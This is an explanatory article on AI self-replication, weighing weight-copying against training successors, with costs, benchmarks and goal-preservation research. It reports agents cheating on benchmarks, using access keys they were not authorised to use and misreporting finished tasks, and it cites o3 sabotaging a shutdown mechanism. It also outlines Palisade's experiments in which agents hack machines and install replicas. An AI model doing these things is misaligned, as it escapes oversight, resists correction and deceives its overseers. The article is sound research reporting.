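# Copying an AI's weights versus training new models as routes to more capability

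## What is the difference between copying an AI and training a new one?

An AI model is a large file of numbers together with a program that runs it. An AI system that can operate computers therefore has two ways to become more powerful. It can copy the file and run the copy, which gives it a second worker with the same abilities and dispositions. Or it can produce a different file, by training a new model or training the existing one further. The resulting model may be more capable, but it may also pursue different goals. A system that can set up and run more copies of itself without human help is called a replicating system. The open question about such systems is how much they could gain from additional copies alone.

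### Weights, instances and training

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. NTIA's *Glossary*, a US government agency's list of terms, describes them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units, and most weights each set the strength of one connection. When a language model receives a text, the layers compute a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The model then picks one token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

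The artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, writes the draw as

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_w \exp(z_w/\tau)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the draw is. The weights affect the result only through the scores. A copy has the same weights, so it produces the same scores for the same text and, at the same temperature, the same probability for every possible next token.

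Two copies can still do different things, even though they share the rule that leads from input to response. An instance is one running process that uses a set of weights, with its own prompt, memory and task, and many instances can run from the same weights at once. If the original answers "yes" to a question seven times in ten, so will an exact copy (a new instance run from an unaltered duplicate of the file), but on any single occasion one may answer "yes" and the other "no". Instances on different jobs also accumulate different text in their memories, which leads to different scores.

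A working AI agent also needs scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and the means to act. A replicating system has to copy this scaffolding along with the weights or rebuild it. Hintze points out that a language model ordinarily cannot read its own weights. However, an agent with a command line on a machine where the weights are stored can duplicate the file and start a new process, as a human administrator would.

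Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes how the network works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections when it makes mistakes. Developers begin with pre-training on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Training compute is the computation used in this whole process, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model.

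Each adjustment to the weights usually changes the scores on more than one example, because the network uses the same weights for every input. An update that improves its answers on chemistry can also change its answers on something unrelated. Any goals or dispositions the model has, apart from what its prompt tells it to do, are stored in the same weights as its skills. Copying the weights therefore preserves those dispositions along with the skills, which training a new model doesn't guarantee.

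Discussions of AI reproduction often involve two forms of training, fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning continues training an existing set of weights on new data or rewards. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. According to *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning preserves the base model's internal representations, whereas distillation passes on the mapping from inputs to outputs and leaves the student with different internals. The student can have any architecture and is usually much smaller, which makes it cheaper to run. Both methods produce a successor, meaning a model with different weights that an AI trains, distils or fine-tunes to act in its place or beside it.

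A successor is not necessarily an improvement. Distillation trains a student model from an existing teacher, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it cannot directly advance the best available capabilities. Its main benefit to a replicating system would be that a smaller student allows more instances to run on the same chips. That is closer to the benefit of copying than to what people usually mean by AI improving itself.

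### Five ways a language model can reproduce

Hintze's November 2026 paper contains the most systematic comparison of the options. He wanted to know whether language models can meet the Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction with heritable variation, so he sorted the options by what passes to the offspring and where differences between parent and offspring come from.

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of one offspring |
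|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | A file copy |
| Retrain from a written "genome" | The text of the genome | Errors as the parent writes the text out | Training a small model |
| Mutate the weights | The weights, with random changes | Mutations that the parent's own program makes | A file copy |
| Teach a child from samples | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors as the parent writes the genome out | Billions of tokens and days of processor time |
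| Copy and fine-tune | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the training text | One fine-tuning run |

The genome in the table is a computer program that the parent model writes out when given a fixed prompt. Running the program builds a new network, the child, and trains it to reproduce the program's text. The program is therefore both code and training data, a double use of a description that the mathematician John von Neumann also proposed for self-reproducing machines. Because the parent writes the genome by the random draw described above, it sometimes gets a character wrong, and the child learns the error. Hintze tested this with networks of about ten thousand to 1.2 million parameters, which learned their own genome and little else.

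A parent AI can create a child by mutating its own weights. It writes a program that loads the weights, changes each one with a small probability by a random amount, and saves the result as the child. This involves no training, so it takes about as much computation as copying a file.

The teaching mode resembles distillation. The child starts from random weights and learns to match the parent's next-token probabilities on text the parent generated, while also learning the genome. For this mode, Hintze used a real but small language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters. After two billion tokens, the child could reproduce the genome well, but its margin above chance on standard benchmarks was only about a third of its parent's. No text the parent can write contains all its knowledge, so the child has to learn from samples, which under-represent whatever the parent rarely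 generates.

In copy-and-fine-tune, the child starts with the parent's weights and then trains on a body of text that it also inherits, and that can change from one generation to the next. Hintze, who did not test this method, calls it "Lamarckian self-modification", after the theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Of his five methods, it looks like the most plausible way for a large model to make something better than itself, because it neither discards nor scrambles the parent's knowledge.

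Copying the weight file is the only mode that produces an exact copy, since the others all change the weights. Mutation changes them at random, and its offspring is a successor only in a loose sense because nothing trains it towards any purpose. Mutation takes almost as little computation as copying, but the child may not respond as its parent did. The table also leaves out how companies produce more capable models, which is by training a new network with more computation, more data or better methods than the last one had. Hintze was studying reproduction, and a lineage that could learn only from its own output would lack most of these advantages.

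### Where the question came from

One of the earliest arguments about the motives of advanced AI covers both routes. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful goal-seeking system would want to improve itself, since better algorithms would help it pursue its goals. It would also want to protect those goals, because even a subtle change to them could ruin its entire future by its present standards. His example was a chess robot, which would also try to break into other machines and copy itself. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) refined the argument and considered what copying implies. Because software agents can duplicate themselves exactly, the survival of a particular body or process need not matter much to them, but they still have an instrumental reason to preserve their goals. He allowed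 for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to become a more trustworthy partner.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide readership, as well as the idea of a single system that becomes vastly more intelligent than people. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky focused more on the number of systems. He argued that AI systems no smarter than humans would be dangerous enough if the computing power that trained the first of them could then run hundreds of millions of copies. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also describes millions of instances in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he combines copying with further training, as some groups of copies might be fine-tuned for particular tasks.

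In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2023) argues that Omohundro's two drives can conflict, so an AI may hold back from building a stronger one that might not share its goals. In *Successor alignment*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, elifland and niplav define the successor alignment problem as the one AIs must solve to build more capable AIs that are aligned to them. Human developers face the same problem when they build AI. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, however, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

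### What "more capability" can mean

Karnofsky's copies and Omohundro's self-improving robot both become more powerful, but in different ways. A system can improve in throughput (how much work it finishes in a day), success rate (its chance of succeeding at a given task), or reach (the range of tasks at which it can succeed at all).

Suppose one copy of an AI takes a day to attempt a task and succeeds one time in ten. Ten copies working on ten different tasks can attempt ten times as much, with the same success rate on each. If all ten work on the same task and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. Researchers call the share of tasks solved by at least one of $k$ attempts coverage, or pass@k. Getting a usable answer from those attempts also requires a verifier, which is a test, program or judge that tells correct attempts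 from wrong ones. Repeating separate attempts doesn't help if a single attempt has no chance of succeeding. To solve such a task, the copies would have to divide it or build on one another's partial results.

Any comparison also has to hold the budget fixed. Per-instance capability is what one instance can do alone with a set amount of time and computation. The amount matters because models have recently improved a good deal just by working through a problem for longer before answering, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Collective capability is what a group of instances can do together on a stated total budget. If a hundred copies outperform one instance, the reason may only be that they used a hundred times as much computation.

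Copying an AI raises throughput, as long as there are chips to run the copies and enough separate jobs to give them, but it does much less to shorten a single job. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter of Bostrom's book on forms of superintelligence, illustrates this with the example of looking up one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller intellects, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Copying supplies the members of a collective. People disagree about whether it can also raise success rates on hard tasks or come close to matching what a better mind could do.

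One commenter on the guide observed that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna, but not a thousand Mozarts. He also estimated informally, from his own lists of major advances, that discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, arguing that a field can absorb only so much new work, however many people produce it. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene said each publishable experiment had been much harder than the one before, and doubted that science would keep its pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. If problems are getting harder, more copies of an AI may still be worth adding, but not if nobody can take in their results.

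Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually produce the others. A large enough collective of ordinary minds might design a better mind. For a replicating system, that would mean using its copies to train a successor, after which the gain would no longer come from copying alone.

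## What does each route cost, and can current AI systems take it?

Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training a new one. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a 54-gigabyte file, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under ten minutes. Training the same model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, would take a thousand high-end chips more than five months. The expense of copying comes later, from running the copies, because each one needs chips for as long as it works.

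### How many copies would one training run pay for?

For each token it reads or writes, a model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations as this forward pass. The total is about $6N$ per token, or $6ND$ for a training run on $D$ tokens. Hintze uses this formula to calculate that even the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took on the order of $10^{23}$ operations to pre-train.

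Suppose a developer spends the same amount of computation on running the finished model. The number of tokens it gets is

$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

Model size cancels out. For $D$ = 36 trillion tokens, the compute used for training could generate 108 trillion tokens. An instance writing 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so the same compute could run about 68,000 instances for a year, or 25 million for a day. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 270,000 instances at once for as long as someone paid for the electricity.

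This calculation leaves out several things, most of which lower the count. A model in training processes thousands of tokens in parallel, but a model generating text produces one token at a time and has to fetch its weights from memory for each one, so the chip waits for data much of the time. Operators reduce this waste by running many instances in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. However, each instance also needs memory for the text it has read and written so far, so long texts limit the batch size.

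Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion per token. The ratio of $3D$ still holds for such a model if $N$ counts only the parameters in use, but the chips have to hold all the model's parameters. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) needed two H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run this model. Qwen3.6-27B does more arithmetic per token, yet it fitted on a single 80-gigabyte A100, an older chip.

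Reinforcement learning pushes the estimate the other way. In this part of post-training, the model writes many attempts at each problem and training rewards the good ones. The formula counts only pre-training, so a developer that spends heavily on reinforcement learning has more chips available to run copies than $3D$ suggests.

The best-known estimates are much higher than 68,000. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes a system that takes $10^{30}$ operations to train and $10^{14}$ per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives $10^{16}$ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. He took these inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts the computation that human-level AI will need, and he assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036. At 50 tokens a second, his numbers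 correspond to a model with a trillion parameters trained on about 170 quadrillion tokens, over 4,000 times as many as Qwen3. The two estimates differ because he assumed a much larger training run, so his result is a poor guide to how many copies today's developers could run.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027. Simple arithmetic comes fairly close to his figure. For the chips that spent three months training a model to run a million instances of it at once, each at 50 tokens a second, the training run would have to use about 130 trillion tokens, less than four times as many as Qwen3's. Fifty tokens a second is roughly fifteen times the pace of ordinary speech, which is at the low end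 of his range for speed.

Both estimates describe what a developer could do with its own chips. A system that had escaped its developer would have to rent, earn or seize other machines. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so a two-chip server for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would cost roughly $44,000 to $53,000 a year. Several instances could share that server, but the system would still need an income or a supply of stolen machines to keep growing. Hintze also expects the size of current models to make their covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change that.

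### Can AI systems copy themselves?

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had made running copies of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five of ten. Critics called the task trivial. The researchers had told the agents to replicate and had given them a command line on a machine that already held their weights, so the task consisted of about 30 steps of routine system administration. The experiment showed that models well behind the best available at the time could manage those steps, but it did not test whether they could find or pay for a machine of their own.

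The following year, *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined the whole process of an AI copying itself. It divided the process into obtaining the weights, getting money or computing power, setting up on new machines, and staying there without humans regaining control, and tested these parts separately with 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 in their hardest versions.

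Those scores are pass@10, which counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with only a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt would clear the 50 percent mark, so the result shows that Claude could sometimes do most of the parts, but is much weaker evidence that it could do them reliably in sequence. The models did well at renting computers through providers' websites. They failed identity checks, and had trouble with realistic protections around weights and with deployments that had to keep running.

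The tests used simulated services in a closed environment. AISI's *RepliBench* announcement explains that a model that cannot do all the parts probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all separately might still fail to combine them. Some models also claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, or refused once they noticed that the environment was simulated. Some of the failures may therefore reflect unwillingness more than inability.

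In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested agents on a single task that required them to break into another machine, install a language model there with the software to run it as an agent, and get it to respond. The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

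| Model | Weights it copied | Working replicas in runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
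| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |

Air and colleagues exclude runs with refusals from the rates they report because they wanted to measure ability. The last column matters for how these models would behave if asked to replicate today, since GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in about three fifths. For most models, breaking in was easier than setting up the copy. In its runs without a refusal, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target 64 percent of the time but produced a working replica only 19 percent of the time.

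A replica could also make further replicas. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Longer chains would often fail at these success rates. If each step succeeded independently one time in three, a three-step chain would succeed about one time in 27.

The experimenters made the break-ins easy. Each target had one simple flaw and no other defences. Each also had chips powerful enough to run the model, which most computers on the internet lack. Success rates would be lower against well-defended machines. But the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent in the nine months between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

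The main obstacle for a closed model is getting hold of its own weights in the first place. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so the supply of machines to run them matters more than the copying.

### Four ways to get a better model

An AI system could run a model more capable than itself by pre-training a new one, fine-tuning a copy of itself, distilling a stronger model, or adopting a stronger open-weight model that someone else trained. The costs of these routes differ by several orders of magnitude.

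Pre-training is the most expensive route. Training the smallest Qwen3 model would take about 90,000 chip-hours on H100s, assuming each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated peak. At the rental prices that Rank and colleagues give, that would cost $225,000 to $270,000. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on the same text would cost 45 times as much, or $10 million to $12 million. These figures cover one successful run and exclude earlier experiments, staff and the collection of the 36 trillion training tokens.

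Copies scattered across many sites would also have to train over ordinary internet links. Chips in a normal training run exchange updates to the weights after every step, which is why developers put them close together. Decentralised methods let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, this way on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the $6ND$ formula, that took $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about half as many as training the smallest Qwen3 model took.

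Fine-tuning a copy is far cheaper because most of the training is already done. On the same assumptions, training a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion more tokens would take about 110 chip-hours, or around $300. Fine-tuning does need more memory than running the model. Standard training stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the pending change and records of earlier changes, compared with two bytes to run the model. The 27-billion-parameter model would need six 80-gigabyte chips for training, but only one to run. Engineers can avoid most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

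The harder problem with fine-tuning is finding data that contain skills the system lacks, or tasks with a reliable way to score its answers. Hintze cites several recent projects in which language models write or select their own fine-tuning data, so the method already exists in an early form.

Distillation gets around the shortage of good data by training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. For each token, the teacher does about $2N_T$ operations and the student about $6N_S$, where $N_T$ and $N_S$ are their parameter counts. To gain ability this way, a system needs access to a teacher stronger than itself. Distilling itself into a smaller model would only let it run more copies. A model with a tenth of the parameters can produce about ten times as much text on the same chips.

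Adopting someone else's model costs no more than copying oneself, because the system only has to download and run a model that someone else has already paid to train. The Claude and GPT models in Palisade's experiment did something very similar when they installed Qwen, a weaker model than themselves, and the same skill would let them install a stronger one. This option depends on what other developers choose to publish, and the adopted model comes with whatever goals its own training gave it.

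### What happens when a model teaches its replacement from scratch?

Hintze measured what a system loses if it trains a successor only on its own output. He first tested which models could write a genome, the program that builds and trains the successor. Five of nine flagship models wrote one that worked for at least two generations. Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B also did, out of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models he ran on local hardware succeeded, all of which had 30 billion parameters or fewer.

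The smallest model that managed it is 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the parent model in his teaching experiment. He therefore had to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B-Base to produce a genome written by a more capable model. He chose this small parent to learn what an escaped model or an amateur could do with affordable hardware.

The parent generated a large body of text, with no topic or question to guide it, in samples of up to 1,024 tokens. The child, a network of the same architecture, trained on the parent's next-token probabilities, which carry more information than the single tokens the parent picked. Hintze saved children from a single training run at points between 25 million and 2 billion tokens, then trained each on 20 percent more text while lowering the learning rate to zero. The child trained on the most text therefore saw 2.4 billion tokens, 1/15,000 of what its parent saw in pre-training.

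Sampling the text and training the largest child took about two days on an H200, a data-centre chip, or three days on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Renting an H200 for two days costs $100 to $200. Once a child had trained on about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote would have worked. Hintze ran one genome from a child trained on 800 million tokens, and it trained a grandchild.

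To measure general ability, Hintze gave parent and child seven standard tests, mostly of science knowledge and common sense, and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{child's accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{parent's accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25 percent, a child scoring 35 percent and a parent scoring 55 percent would give a recovery of one third. The largest child averaged about that over the seven tests. It agreed with its parent most on text like the parent's own samples, and it kept more of the facts on which the parent's confidence had been highest.

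Hintze then extrapolated the trend to larger bodies of text, and two of his projections seem to disagree. The curve that best fits the test results levels off at a recovery of 0.41 ± 0.09, so even with 100 billion tokens the child would have less than half of its parent's margin over chance. Yet he also writes that a child trained on 10 billion tokens "would know about two thirds" of what its parent knows. The two statements cannot describe the same measure. He does not say which measure the second one uses, but it may be his separate 100-fact quiz, on which the parent scored 79.

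Neither projection is reliable. A straight line fits the test results as well as the curve that levels off, and 10 billion tokens is five times the largest amount he tried. There is better evidence that the child's next-token probabilities will keep differing from the parent's. That difference shrinks towards a floor above zero, and a curve without a floor fits much worse, although the floor's height depends on which children the fit includes.

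Training on more text would also take longer. Hintze estimates that training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and that training a hundred of them on one RTX 5090 would take about four and a half years. Teaching a child from scratch is a poor choice for a system that can copy its own file, because it takes far more resources and produces a weaker model. The result doesn't count against fine-tuning, in which the child starts with everything the parent has learned.

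### How good are AI agents at training models?

PostTrainBench (Rank and colleagues, March 2026) provides the most direct evidence on fine-tuning. An agent has ten hours and one H100 to raise a small base model's score on one test, in mathematics, coding, science, health advice, creative writing or the use of software tools. The base models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The agent gets no starter code or training data, but it can search the internet and use any training method. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations, each of which costs up to about $30 in chip time.

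Without training, the base models averaged 7.5 percent. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average to 23.2 percent, while the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained averaged 51.1 percent. Part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The untrained base models averaged 18.1 percent when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer*, a paper from November 2026, reports scores of 32.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its best result is 39.0 percent, from a team of agents that all run on GLM-5.2. One agent proposes a change to the training, another carries it out, and a third examines the effect. They change one component at a time so they can tell what made the score rise or fall. A single GLM-5.2 agent scored 31.7 percent, so working as a team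 added about seven points with no change to the weights.

The team also drew on a library of more than 300 research papers. In a smaller test on one base model, removing the planning stage that used this library lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5 percent. Some of the agents' success therefore comes from methods that human researchers had already published. A replicating system could read the same papers, but it would need other sources of ideas once it had used them up.

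Agents can already beat human teams on narrow targets. One brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, against 67 percent for Google's own version. Agents have the advantage of training for a single test, while a company wants a model that is good at everything, but companies benefit from using thousands of chip-hours for post-training.

Agents also sometimes cheated. Some trained on the test questions or used access keys they had found but weren't authorized to use, and some downloaded a finished model from its developer and submitted it as their own. The benchmark forbids submitting a downloaded model, but outside a benchmark this is just adopting an open-weight model, and it is often the cheapest way to get a better one.

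None of this shows that an agent can improve itself. The models in PostTrainBench are far smaller than the agents that train them, and the internet has plenty of data and advice for improving models of that size. A frontier agent that fine-tunes a copy of itself has no stronger model to imitate and fewer ready-made examples of what it cannot yet do.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks on the study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked at performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively credits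 AI assistance with about 80 percent of it.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The commentator Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. However, METR measured AI systems working with Anthropic's researchers on Anthropic's chips. A replicating system on its own would have neither, which could make it harder to keep up with such a company.

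AI systems look less capable in tests of unaided work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models scored 65 percent on average in October 2026. In an earlier attempt in February, which used a different set of tasks, models failed every one.

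A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65 percent. None of the six models she tested fully met the standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI that trained a successor without human researchers would have to decide which experiments to run and whether the new model was better. The models did worst on these kinds of judgement.

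## Does an exact copy keep the original's goals?

An exact copy keeps the original's goals if a goal is a pattern in what a system would do across many contexts, such as finding some way to bend more metal wherever it is. Given the same context, meaning the same prompt, memory and everything else it has read or written so far, the copy is as likely as the original to produce any given output, so it would show the same patterns.

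However, the argument applies to two instances in the same context, and their contexts diverge as soon as they start work. It also doesn't show that systems with the same goal would pursue the same outcome. For example, two people who each want to be president have the same goal but want different outcomes, since only one of them can succeed.

### Goals about oneself

Salib raises this problem in his paper on why AIs may avoid self-improvement. He considers an AI that makes millions of exact copies of itself instead of training a successor, and grants that the copies would have identical goals. But if the AI's goal is to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, its copy will want to maximise the amount that the copy bends, and the two will compete for the same supply. Each instance $i$ tries to maximise $b_i$, the amount that it bends. Instances that only wanted metal to be bent,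 by any instance, would all try to maximise the total, $\sum_j b_j$, and would have no reason to compete.

A goal is self-referential if it concerns what the agent itself does or gets. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call such goals "indexical" in *How to Count AIs* and observe that most human goals are like this. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat the pair as a single agent. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of an AI could be one agent or a thousand, depending on what their goals refer to.

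Salib expects self-referential goals to be the default because of how models are trained. Rewarding a model whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would teach it very little, since the reward would hardly depend on what the model did. Developers therefore reward a model for its own output, and he infers that the goals it learns will probably be about its own output too.

The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If the model is the only one bending metal during training, wanting to bend metal itself and wanting metal to be bent by anyone lead to the same actions and earn the same reward, so the reward alone cannot favour one goal over the other. Salib himself argues that models can learn goals that merely coincided with the reward in training, and an impartial goal could be one of these. Language models also learn about goals before they receive any rewards, from text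 by people who want things for themselves, for others and for the world. An assistant rewarded for helpful answers might want users to get help from anyone or, as Arbel and colleagues suggest, want to be the one who helps.

Developers may also start rewarding models for joint work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that elaborate prompts will not remain the main way to coordinate groups of agents. A model rewarded when its team succeeds has less reason to treat another instance as a rival, at least within the team.

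Even a self-referential goal differs between copies only if "I" means the individual instance. If a model identified with its weights, metal bent by any copy would count as metal it had bent itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how much this matters. For each of five definitions of "I", they fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined the word that way. They filtered out anything in the dialogues that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement. They then asked each model about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences. The table gives the average results in percent.

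| What the model learned to call "I" | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Its weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Its model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Its objective | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Its preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
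| The running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

Before the extra training, the models almost never regarded the other deployment as themselves, which fits Salib's account. They were slightly more willing to hand over to an unrelated system than to an identical one. Models that had learned to identify with their weights accepted shutdown in 74 percent of cases if an identical deployment took over, but in only 18 percent if the replacement was unrelated. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the models could not act on their choices. Still, the results suggest that a model's view of its copies depends on a detail of training that, according to Hao and Ho, published specifications for AI models mostly leave unspecified.

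Arbel and colleagues also cite a shutdown experiment by Palisade, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt added that the machine held "the only copy of you", models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies, since a model that cared only about its own process would have no reason to care whether other copies existed. But the prompt also warned that the model would never run again after a shutdown. That warning could also affect a model that cares only about its own process, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

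### Same weights, different instructions

Much of an AI agent's goal at any moment comes from its prompt, so copies can work against each other even if nothing in their weights makes them rivals. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite a program on a shared machine. Each had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) notes that instances with conflicting objectives sabotaged one another.

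A replicating system could avoid this by giving all its copies the same overall goal. The copies would then have to keep to that goal over long runs, but language-model agents sometimes gradually depart from their assigned goals, which researchers call "goal drift."

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) designed the original test, which they describe in their *Technical Report* on the subject. An agent manages a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news stories and emails from clients and staff push it towards the other goal without ever ordering it to switch. The drift score is

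$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal under pressure, and $\phi_b$ is the share it invests that way without pressure. An agent that goes from 80 percent to 60 percent scores 0.2.

Given a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. With that wording, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues found evidence that drift grows with context length because models become more likely to continue patterns already in the text.

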